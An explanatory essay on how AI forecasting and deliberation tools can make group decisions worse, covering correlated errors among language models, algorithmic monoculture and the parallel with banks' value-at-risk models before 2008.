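# How AI forecasting and deliberation tools can make group decisions worse

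## What the tools do and what it means for a decision to get worse

AI decision tools are software that helps groups make decisions by forecasting events, summarising opinions, drafting compromises or combining many judgements into one. Most recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write forecasts and summaries. Investment firms, research institutes and city governments already use or are testing them. Supporters expect the tools to reduce avoidable mistakes, but they can also make a group's decisions worse. They can do this in very different ways, and distinguishing these requires some explanation of how groups decide.

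### The steps of a group decision

Suppose a town council in a river valley must decide every spring whether to put up temporary flood barriers. The councillors gather evidence, such as the depth of snow upstream, and each judges how likely a flood is. They exchange views, and someone sums them up. Then they aggregate their judgements, which means combining them into one by a rule such as an average, a vote, a market price or a written summary. Finally, the council acts. Real groups skip steps and return to earlier ones, but every AI tool is used at one or more of these steps.

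AI forecasters enter the decision process early. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. The system searches the news, produces several forecasts of the same event, uses a supervisor agent (a further AI process) to reconcile them, and then statistically corrects the result for the biases of LLMs. One product therefore gathers the evidence, judges it and combines the judgements before anyone in the firm sees a number. The same laboratory also builds systems that act, and according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, its AI manages billions of dollars.

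AI tools also make forecasts for public policy. In mid-May 2026, an AI model run by RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, put the chance that Iran's regime would fall before 2027 at 20%, as Naik (2026) reported in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models*. RAND's forecasting director said the results should show policymakers how sanctions or diplomacy would change such probabilities. That month, the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft gave its clients a machine-learning index of the chance of war in a given country over the next twelve months.

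Opinion summarisers are used when a group exchanges views, to condense what thousands of people wrote into a few themes. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives two American cases. Engaged California, a state programme, uses such tools, and its first topic was rebuilding Los Angeles after the 2025 fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long written responses on a contested land-use question.

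An AI mediator does more than summarise participants' opinions. It uses them to write statements meant to win broad agreement. There is less evidence that institutions use these mediators. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), discusses AI tools that draft consensus statements, but 32 of the 50 cases of AI in citizen participation that the OECD studied were pilots or ad hoc efforts.

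Prediction markets combine traders' forecasts into a price. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% probability. AI systems now trade in these markets alongside people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are about trading profits. It is far less clear whether any public body bases decisions on prices that AI traders help set.

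Many practitioners want people to keep making the final decisions. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a conference session in June 2026 that predictive tools should take an official up to the point of decision, and that a human should then judge and bear responsibility (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). The rule is sensible, but it does little about errors introduced earlier. If a summary has left out the letters from the lowest street in town, the councillors will base their judgement on an incomplete account.

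### Why groups can beat individuals

Suppose 25 councillors each estimate the river's peak level. Each estimate equals the true level plus an error that averages zero over many occasions and has variance (average squared error) σ². If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has variance σ²/n, so the typical error shrinks from σ to σ/√n. If each councillor is typically off by 10 centimetres, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 2 centimetres.

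Voting has a similar property, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. If three members are each right 60% of the time, independently, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With eleven members, the majority is right about 75% of the time. When members are usually wrong, voting makes the group less accurate than its individual members. If three members are each right 40% of the time, again independently, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

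All of this depends on the errors being independent, with no shared bias. If every councillor reads the same faulty gauge, averaging their estimates leaves the gauge's error unchanged.

Groups also have an advantage because their members know different things. One councillor may have heard that a sluice gate upstream is stuck, while another remembers which cellars flooded last time. By combining such facts, the group can reach a conclusion that no member could have reached alone.

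### How groups fail without AI

Groups often do not put together the facts their members know. Suppose three councillors must choose between two sites for a permanent barrier. Six good reasons favour site A and four favour site B. All three councillors know the four reasons for B, but each knows only two of the reasons for A, and no two councillors know the same ones. Each councillor therefore arrives with a count of four to two for B, and only a full exchange would show them that the true count is six to four for A.

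Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 how badly groups handle it. Part of the problem is chance. If each member mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, a fact that only one member knows comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Social pressure makes the problem worse. The people who speak first and most tend to hold the view that most members held beforehand, later speakers soften their doubts, and junior members may keep theirs to themselves.

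Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which is called group polarisation. If most of the council leans towards doing without barriers, most of the arguments members hear will favour that option, and those who want to fit in have a reason to shift the same way. Moving further is not always a mistake. Three people who start at even odds and each reach 70% on separate evidence should together arrive at about 93%, but it would be a mistake to move that far after hearing the same evidence three times.

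Vague language hides some of these failures. At the Harvard session Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, pointed out that an expert's "distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He added that high-status experts have little to gain from giving a number, since a wrong one damages their reputation. A council can therefore agree on a phrase even when its members' estimates of the risk differ widely.

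Remedies existed long before LLMs. *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment that compared four ways for groups to estimate sales. Some groups talked until they agreed. Others started from their average estimate and looked for reasons it might be too high or too low. A third set picked their best member and submitted that person's estimate. The rest used the Delphi technique, in which members give anonymous estimates over several rounds without meeting face to face, so they feel much less pressure to conform.

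### Keeping score

A group can check numerical forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Say a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that do not. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average to a Brier score of about 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

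ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, uses an index on which higher scores are better, unlike Brier scores. Constant fifty-fifty answers score 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The typical superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, scores 68.9, and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened, and 31.1% to each of a list of events that all failed to happen. That equals a Brier score of 0.311², or just under 0.10. This is far better than guessing but still far from perfect, even though AI forecasters now equal or beat the top humans on conventional questions, as Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

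A better score does not guarantee a better decision. Suppose barriers cost the town 1 million a year, a flood without barriers costs 20 million, and one spring in ten brings a flood. Barriers are then worth putting up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. Over ten typical years, a forecaster who says 30% every year has a Brier score of 0.13, and one who says 4% every year has a better (lower) score of 0.09. A council that follows the first forecaster puts up barriers every spring and spends 10 million over the decade. A council that follows the second never puts them up and loses 20 million. The council's decision depends on whether the forecast is above or below 5%, which the Brier score does not measure.

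### The case for the tools

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the general case for such tools. It begins by noting that human institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, responded poorly to the early warnings of COVID-19 and rushed into wars that all sides later regretted. Qureshi traces such failures to two causes. Sometimes people misread the facts or fail to see what is coming, and sometimes they know of the problem but cannot coordinate a response.

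Of the proposed tools, fact checkers and forecasting systems would address the misreading, while negotiation aids and systems that verify whether each party keeps to an agreement would address the failures to coordinate. The coordination tools might matter for avoiding war, for example. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often fight instead of accepting a less destructive settlement because they cannot share information or make commitments that the other side will believe.

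If advanced AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, institutions will face harder choices with less time for each. Useful technology can also go unused for years. Qureshi notes that the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines was shown to work by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Working on decision tools now could shorten a similar delay.

Qureshi guesses that the tools will prevent bad outcomes more often than they enable them, and would like to see a few hundred people working on them for now. Qureshi answers three objections: that companies will build the tools anyway, that the work might speed up dangerous AI, and that people might misuse the results. These objections do not include the possibility that a tool leaves a well-meaning group worse off, and much of the disagreement about these systems depends on how common that is.

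### Worse than what?

A group's decision with a tool should be compared with the decision the same group would make on the same question without it, not with a perfect decision. Unaided human judgement can be very poor. In Harford's retelling, the subject-matter specialists whose predictions Tetlock collected for a 2005 book did barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Weinberg judges that Fort Collins could not have engaged with thousands of long responses at all without AI, so the realistic alternative to a flawed summary may have been no summary. The OECD counts failure to adopt AI as a risk in its own right. But a council that already collects anonymous estimates and averages them has more to lose from a new tool than one that defers to whoever speaks first.

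The comparison also has to cover many decisions, because one bad outcome may be bad luck. A council that leaves the barriers in storage when the true flood risk is 3% may have made the right decision even if a flood follows.

In December 2020 Dawn Drescher, who was starting a project to help communities make better decisions together, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, what could go wrong if it succeeded. *How might better collective decision-making backfire?* (Drescher, 2020) distinguished tools that fail to improve decisions from tools that improve them and cause harm by doing so. Much of the later writing blurs this distinction. Drescher's example of failure was legibility, the problem that collaborative tools need people to put their knowledge into words and some of the most skilled practitioners cannot. Among the harms of success, contributors listed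 a loss of experimentation once everyone follows the same best practice, and more effective action by a group against people it hates. Those two harms fall on different people and call for different remedies, so it helps to treat them and the failure to improve decisions as three separate outcomes.

The tool may mislead the group. It may forecast a 4% risk when the true risk is 10%, or report a consensus that does not exist, and the council then makes a decision that serves its own aims less well. A more accurate tool would fix this.

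An accurate tool may still do damage by changing how the group thinks or how the world responds. Tests of accuracy can't detect this damage. Harford compares getting a forecast at the push of a button to having an LLM write an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked for it has missed out on the thinking. Tetlock and two co-authors found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, but a council that only receives a number doesn't get that benefit. Residents who read the forecast may also move away or stop maintaining their own defences, which changes the losses the council was trying to weigh.

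A tool may also work as intended but serve a harmful aim. Suppose the town's barriers push the water onto a village downstream. A better forecast then helps the council protect the town by flooding the village, so every improvement in the tool makes matters worse for the villagers. Qureshi responds to the worry about misuse by arguing that people with truly malicious intentions are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding. Malice may well be uncommon, but the councillors in this example harm the village without any ill will and with a perfect understanding of the river.

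## Different AI models that make the same mistakes

Suppose the town council buys flood forecasts from three AI companies, and all three give a flood about a 4% chance. The councillors may feel that three separate advisers agree, and leave the barriers in storage. But if the models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, the second and third forecasts add little to the first. Statisticians call such errors correlated. Averages and votes work by letting separate mistakes cancel out, so they do little to correct correlated ones.

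### How many independent judgements a group is worth

Take N judgements of the same quantity, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² each, and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each, so:

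variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of n independent judgements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements, which is how many independent ones would be worth as much as the correlated set:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is 0, n equals N, and when r is 1, n equals 1 however large N is. As N grows, n approaches 1/r. Three judgements with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones, and adding more judgements with the same correlation can't raise that above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

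People's errors are correlated too. Averaging 25 independent estimates of the river's peak level cut the typical error from 10 centimetres to 2. If the councillors' errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they all remember the same past floods, averaging their 25 estimates is only as accurate as averaging 4.3 independent ones, and the typical error is 4.8 centimetres. Adding another hundred councillors would reduce it only to 4.5.

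The formula assumes that the judgements are equally good, that every pair is equally correlated, and that errors average zero. A shared bias, like that of the faulty gauge, therefore adds to the error the formula predicts.

### Why disagreement improves an average

Another relation holds exactly on every single question, with no assumption about correlations. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in the 1990s:

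squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.22. The mean forecast is 0.6, and the squared distances from it are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.06. The relation gives the squared error of the mean forecast as 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16, which matches the direct calculation, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

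Because the spread is never negative, an average forecast always does at least as well as its members do on average. It can still do much worse than the best member, who scored 0.01 here. More varied forecasts don't always improve the group's score. If all three forecasters had said 0.6, the average squared error would have been 0.16 with no spread, and the group would have scored the same as it did. The original trio's wider spread only offset their larger individual errors.

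### How alike the models' answers are

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers over 350 models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measures how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the leaderboard of the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

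Models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. As models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

But random choice is a weak baseline, because exam writers make some wrong answers tempting on purpose and people fall for the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a more informative comparison, between models and people. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as right. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Sets of ten human answers to this and two similar tests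 were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority of people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared was not counted as a mistake.

Kohli's results also show that agreement between models can be misleading. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using models from different companies would barely have helped, because the correlation was only 0.05 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

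Repeated answers from a single model help even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, while independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. The thirty answers varied independently around a wrong value, and averaging removes only the variation. When copies of a model debated, the spread of their answers fell by 93% but the shared error hardly changed. If a council sees AI agents reach a consensus through debate, the agents may therefore be copies of one model that still share its error. Debate between different models is more promising. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), it has improved accuracy where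 debate between identical models did not.

### A vote that loses to one of its members

Asking several LLMs a legal question and taking the most common answer can be less accurate than asking the best one. Lawyers and judges already use LLMs, and some may hope to catch errors this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. On questions that several models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

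The majority vote scored lower than the four best of the 15 models, partly because the models made the same mistakes and partly because the vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. Manrique and colleagues cite only the shared mistakes when they conclude that majority voting does not help, but two of the models scored below 60%. The vote beat the models' average score of about 75% by nearly ten points, so someone who did not know which model was best could sensibly have preferred it. Shared mistakes still lowered the vote's accuracy substantially. If 15 models each had a 75% chance of being right on every question, independently of one another, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

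At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Multiple-choice tests hide shared ignorance in this way. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested a pool of models on 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when they could choose from a list, but all of them failed on ten questions when they had to write their own answers. Five LLM judges graded the written answers, so some of those failures could be grading errors that the judges shared.

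### Forecasting the same events

Unlike a legal answer, an excellent forecast can look wrong afterwards, which makes correlated errors between AI forecasters harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, after the outcomes were known. The models saw only each question's title and background. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

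Spiro concludes from this that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but 1.3 is the formula's limit for an unlimited number of models. For three, the formula gives 1.2. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

However, the correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models' judgement has in common, because chance in how events turn out affects every model's error. Two perfect forecasters would know the true chance of every event but not how it will turn out. When both give an event an 80% chance, their errors are both −0.2 if it happens and both 0.8 if it does not. Their errors are the same on every question, so the correlation is 1, although neither forecaster has made a mistake.

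Luck can produce a high correlation between the errors of forecasters whose own mistakes are independent. Suppose half the events have a true chance of 20% and the other half 80%. Two forecasters each start from the true chance and toss their own coin to decide whether to add or subtract 20 percentage points. Luck contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the coin toss contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Only the luck is common to both, so the correlation is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, which is higher than Spiro's figure.

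The human forecasts on the same questions allow a rough correction for luck. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, while the three models averaged about 0.175. Luck also affects the human forecasts, so it should account for no more than about 0.084 of the models' squared error. Removing that much leaves a correlation slightly above 0.5, and removing less would leave a higher one. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect news that was available to the human forecasters but not to the models. At a correlation of 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, which is more than 1.2 but still far from three.

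Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but does not report the figure for individual Metaculus forecasters on these questions. Their errors would also reflect the luck in how the questions turned out. In addition, the three models are old and did far worse than the human crowd, whereas the best AI systems now score almost as well as the typical superforecaster on ForecastBench.

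Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used five newer models and compared their forecasts with one another, so that luck did not inflate the similarity. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that the team had trained further on forecasting questions. All five received news search results and then forecast 113 events from a 2025 tournament.

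The team then scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure how much each model contributed, the team removed each in turn and found the best remaining combination. On a scale where constant fifty-fifty answers score 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, removing Grok lowered the best score by 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the other models'.

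The gains are small, and the evidence for them is weak. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and reported no confidence intervals. A different set of questions might well have produced a different ranking.

### When many institutions rely on the same model

Correlated errors have a different effect when the models advise many groups instead of one. Suppose ten towns along the river each use an AI forecaster that fails to warn of a flood 5% of the time. On average, 0.5 towns per flood get no warning, whether the towns share one model or use ten independent ones. But all ten towns go without a warning in 5% of floods if they share a model, compared with about one in ten trillion floods (0.05¹⁰) if their models are independent.

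Whether the towns should share a model depends on how the damage adds up. If a town that fails can borrow pumps and shelter from its neighbours, ten failures at once are far worse than ten separate ones, so different models are safer. If all the towns stand behind one continuous flood wall, a single failure is enough for disaster, so sharing a model is safer. The shared model fails 5% of the time, while at least one of ten independent models fails 40% of the time.

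A monoculture, named after the farming of a single crop, is a situation in which many decision makers rely on one model or on models that make similar mistakes. It can arise even when the models look quite different. Suppose ten models each fail on 5% of floods. One flood in a hundred has an unusual feature that misleads all of them, and their errors are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two models' errors is then only about 0.19, but all ten fail together on about one flood in a hundred, which is about a hundred billion times as often as they would if all their errors were independent.

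Chen points out that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all the models will be wrong together. Suppose models A and B are each wrong half the time, independently. If model C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If C is instead wrong exactly when only one of A and B is wrong, all three are never wrong together. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both cases. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula, the kind of formula banks used before 2008 to estimate joint defaults, predicted 2.3% from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared failures, but the formula underestimated joint failures on programming tasks too.

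Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm can do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had used it.

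A small example shows how. There are three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's own ranking puts the outstanding one first two-thirds of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. The algorithm puts that applicant first 80% of the time, and second or third 10% of the time each. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
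|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the outstanding applicant if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 45.0% chance, compared with 45.8% if both rank applicants themselves. When the firms rank separately, the second to hire may still notice the outstanding applicant if the first missed them, but when they share the algorithm, the second takes the next applicant on the same faulty list.

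The loss is less than one percentage point, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the outstanding applicant first more than about 83% of the time. The argument also depends on the firms choosing from the same pool. It could apply to research funders looking for neglected projects, but not to ten towns that each forecast their own flood. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose "a grave risk" to overall welfare there. It leaves open how much harm monoculture does under other theoretical assumptions.

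Firms' use of similar models may affect applicants differently from the firms themselves. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms ranked people in unrelated ways, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of LLMs, about 20% got none, though some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job. In another simulation, firms competed to fill one place each. When they all used the same model, the applicants who were hired got better matches on average, because those the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose among them.

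### Accuracy against variety

AI models that make similar errors can still give a better estimate than a more varied group of people if each model is accurate enough. The 25 councillors, with a correlation of 0.2, were worth 4.3 independent judgements, and their average was typically off by 4.8 centimetres. Three AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only 1.2 independent judgements. But if each model is typically off by less than about 5.2 centimetres, compared with 10 for each councillor, the average of the three models is still the better estimate. The council should then use the models, provided it counts their agreement as roughly one opinion, not three.

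Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and variety in their hiring simulation. Firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Variety still helped, since among the arrangements that used LLMs, firms made the worst hires when they all relied on one randomly chosen model.

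Forecasts from human research teams can also be strongly correlated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from dozens of teams. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined a selection of these teams' models and found an average correlation of about 0.60 between their errors in forecasting cases. At that level, 28 models are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. Most teams used the same few data sources, such as counts of cases and deaths, and each tuned its model to be accurate on its own. Like Spiro, Dudley and Eisenberg measured error as the gap between forecast and outcome, so events no one could have foreseen raise their figure as well as Spiro's.

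The combined COVID-19 forecast had 66% of the error of a simple baseline that repeated the latest figure. The best single model had 67%, so combining 28 models was barely more accurate than using the best one. But the median model had 87%, and nobody knew beforehand which would be best. Combining forecasts protects a group from picking a bad one, even when the models are too similar for combining them to have much other benefit.

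A group can recover some of the lost value by choosing models that make different mistakes. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if models' errors were independent, the best team of a given size would be the most accurate models. This rule can fail when errors are correlated. They propose adding models one at a time, each time choosing the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. In tests on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this method did better than choosing the most accurate models.

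Their analysis also shows the limits of such methods. If each model is right 80% of the time and the formula's correlation is 0.5, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of models is wrong about 12% of the time. With independent errors, it would almost never be wrong. Better selection helps by lowering the correlation. Kohli calculates that reducing it from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2.

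The gains from mixing models depend on finding different models of similar quality. Chen had every possible trio from 15 models vote on answers to a hard test, and the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member. In contrast, mixes of models with similar accuracy beat repeated answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five comparable small models cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

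People may also add variety, at least while they don't absorb the models' errors. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and LLM forecast errors are positively correlated too, so adding human judgement to an AI forecast will often help less than one might expect from how different people and machines are.

All these selection methods need a record of how the models did on similar questions with known answers. A company that forecasts sales every week soon has this record. The town council makes only one flood decision a year, so it would need decades to learn which of its three models makes different mistakes from the other two on those decisions.

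## Banks' risk models before 2008

Before 2008, banks had plenty of data but relied on risk models that could fail at the same time. By mid-1998, most financial institutions measured the risk of their investments with similar techniques, and regulators had written those techniques into their rules. Ten years later, some of the world's largest banks and insurers were losing tens of billions of dollars on securities that had been certified as almost perfectly safe with the help of another family of models. Economists had warned about both uses of models, and some of the people who built the models distrusted them.

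### What value-at-risk measures

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given period. Suppose a bank looks back over 1,000 trading days and finds that its present investments would have lost more than 2 million on ten of them. Its one-day VaR at the 99% level is then 2 million. If the bank instead assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, its 99% VaR is 2.33 times the portfolio's value times the standard deviation of its daily returns, called its volatility. A portfolio of 100 million with a volatility of 1% then has a VaR of 2.33 million.

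Value at risk (VaR) is attractive because it puts shares, bonds and currencies on one scale, and a director with no training in statistics can understand it. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, based its trading-risk rules on the 99% VaR.

Value at risk (VaR) doesn't measure how large a bank's losses could be on its worst days. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that a bank with a VaR of $1 million might have a maximum possible loss of $1.1 million or $100 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR, would distinguish these cases, but a bank needs much more data to check its accuracy than to check VaR's.

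VaR can make a reckless portfolio look safer than a prudent one. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) gives an example from the mathematician Marco Avellaneda. A $100 bond pays $2 in interest 99% of the time and otherwise loses its whole value. One investor buys 100 different bonds of this kind that default independently, and another puts the same $10,000 into just one of them. At the 95% level, the diversified investor's VaR is $106, the result of three defaults (a $300 loss, less $194 in interest on the other bonds). The other investor has a 1% chance of losing the full $10,000, but VaR shows no risk because 1% is below the 5% cut-off.

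A bank can exploit this blind spot. Daníelsson describes how it can lower its VaR by trading options. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of losing more than 10 million and wants to report a VaR of 5 million. It buys options that cover all its losses beyond 5 million, and helps pay for them by selling three times as many options that oblige it to cover someone else's losses beyond 10 million on the same investments. It now loses 5 million on a day when it would have lost 8 million, but 35 million on a day when it would have lost 20 million. Its reported VaR has halved, but its most extreme losses have grown. The trade is legal, and it works because the rule depends on only one point in the range of possible losses.

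Regulators wanted banks to estimate the ten-day loss that should be exceeded only one time in a hundred, but even an honest bank had too little data to do this directly. A year of trading contains just 25 separate ten-day periods. Daníelsson estimated that a direct calculation needs at least 3,000 days of data, or about twelve years. Most banks instead multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten, as the Basel Committee recommended. This method is correct if returns are normally distributed, independent and equally volatile at all times, but actual returns don't meet any of these conditions.

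Daníelsson also checked several standard models against market data from the 1990s. If a 99% VaR is right, losses exceed it on 1% of days. Under the model that assumed normal returns, losses exceeded it on 0.37 to 2.18 times as many days as they should have, depending on the asset and how much past data the estimate used. These were off-the-shelf models, and Daníelsson accepts that a skilled risk manager could do better for a particular portfolio. Combining all of a bank's positions into one figure for the regulator is harder, and a bank is most likely to fall back on the standard models for that task.

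### How shared risk limits can deepen a crash

VaR also leaves out the effect of other banks using the same measure. Suppose 20 banks each hold 100 million worth of the same shares, and each caps its VaR at 2.33 million. At a volatility of 1%, all of them are at their limit. Then bad news raises the measured volatility to 1.25%. Each bank's VaR rises to 2.9 million, so each has to cut its holding to 80 million.

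One bank could sell 20 million without moving the price much, but when twenty banks have to sell 400 million at once, the price drops. The drop raises measured volatility. If that reaches 2%, the limit lets each bank hold only 50 million, and all of them have to sell again. The institutions that might have bought the cheap shares can't, because they have reached the same limit, so a cautious rule meant to protect each bank from a crash causes one when they all follow it.

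Economists call such risk endogenous, meaning that it arises partly from the behaviour of the people trying to measure it. Daníelsson contrasts it with the weather, which doesn't change when a meteorologist forecasts it. In calm markets the difference hardly matters, since some people sell while others buy, and their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis they all want to do the same thing, so the statistics a bank collected in calm years no longer describe the market.

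Daníelsson and colleagues describe two cases. In 1987 many American investors used portfolio insurance, which meant selling futures contracts as prices fell in order to limit losses. It worked while only some of them needed to sell. In the crash that October they all tried to sell, and the futures market stopped functioning properly. In 1998 banks and hedge funds had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy dollar assets. Russia's default that August weakened the dollar, and in October the banks and funds rushed to undo the trade together. The dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

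Both cases support the general claim that similar strategies can turn a fall into a rout, but neither is a clean test of VaR. The 1987 crash came before any VaR rules, and Daníelsson accepts that most banks would sensibly reduce their exposure after a shock even if no regulator required it. The argument that regulation makes this worse rests mainly on theoretical models that Daníelsson built with Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand. In their simulations, VaR rules stop the boldest institutions from buying when others need to sell. Prices then fall further and take longer to recover, and a market that would have survived without the rules can collapse.

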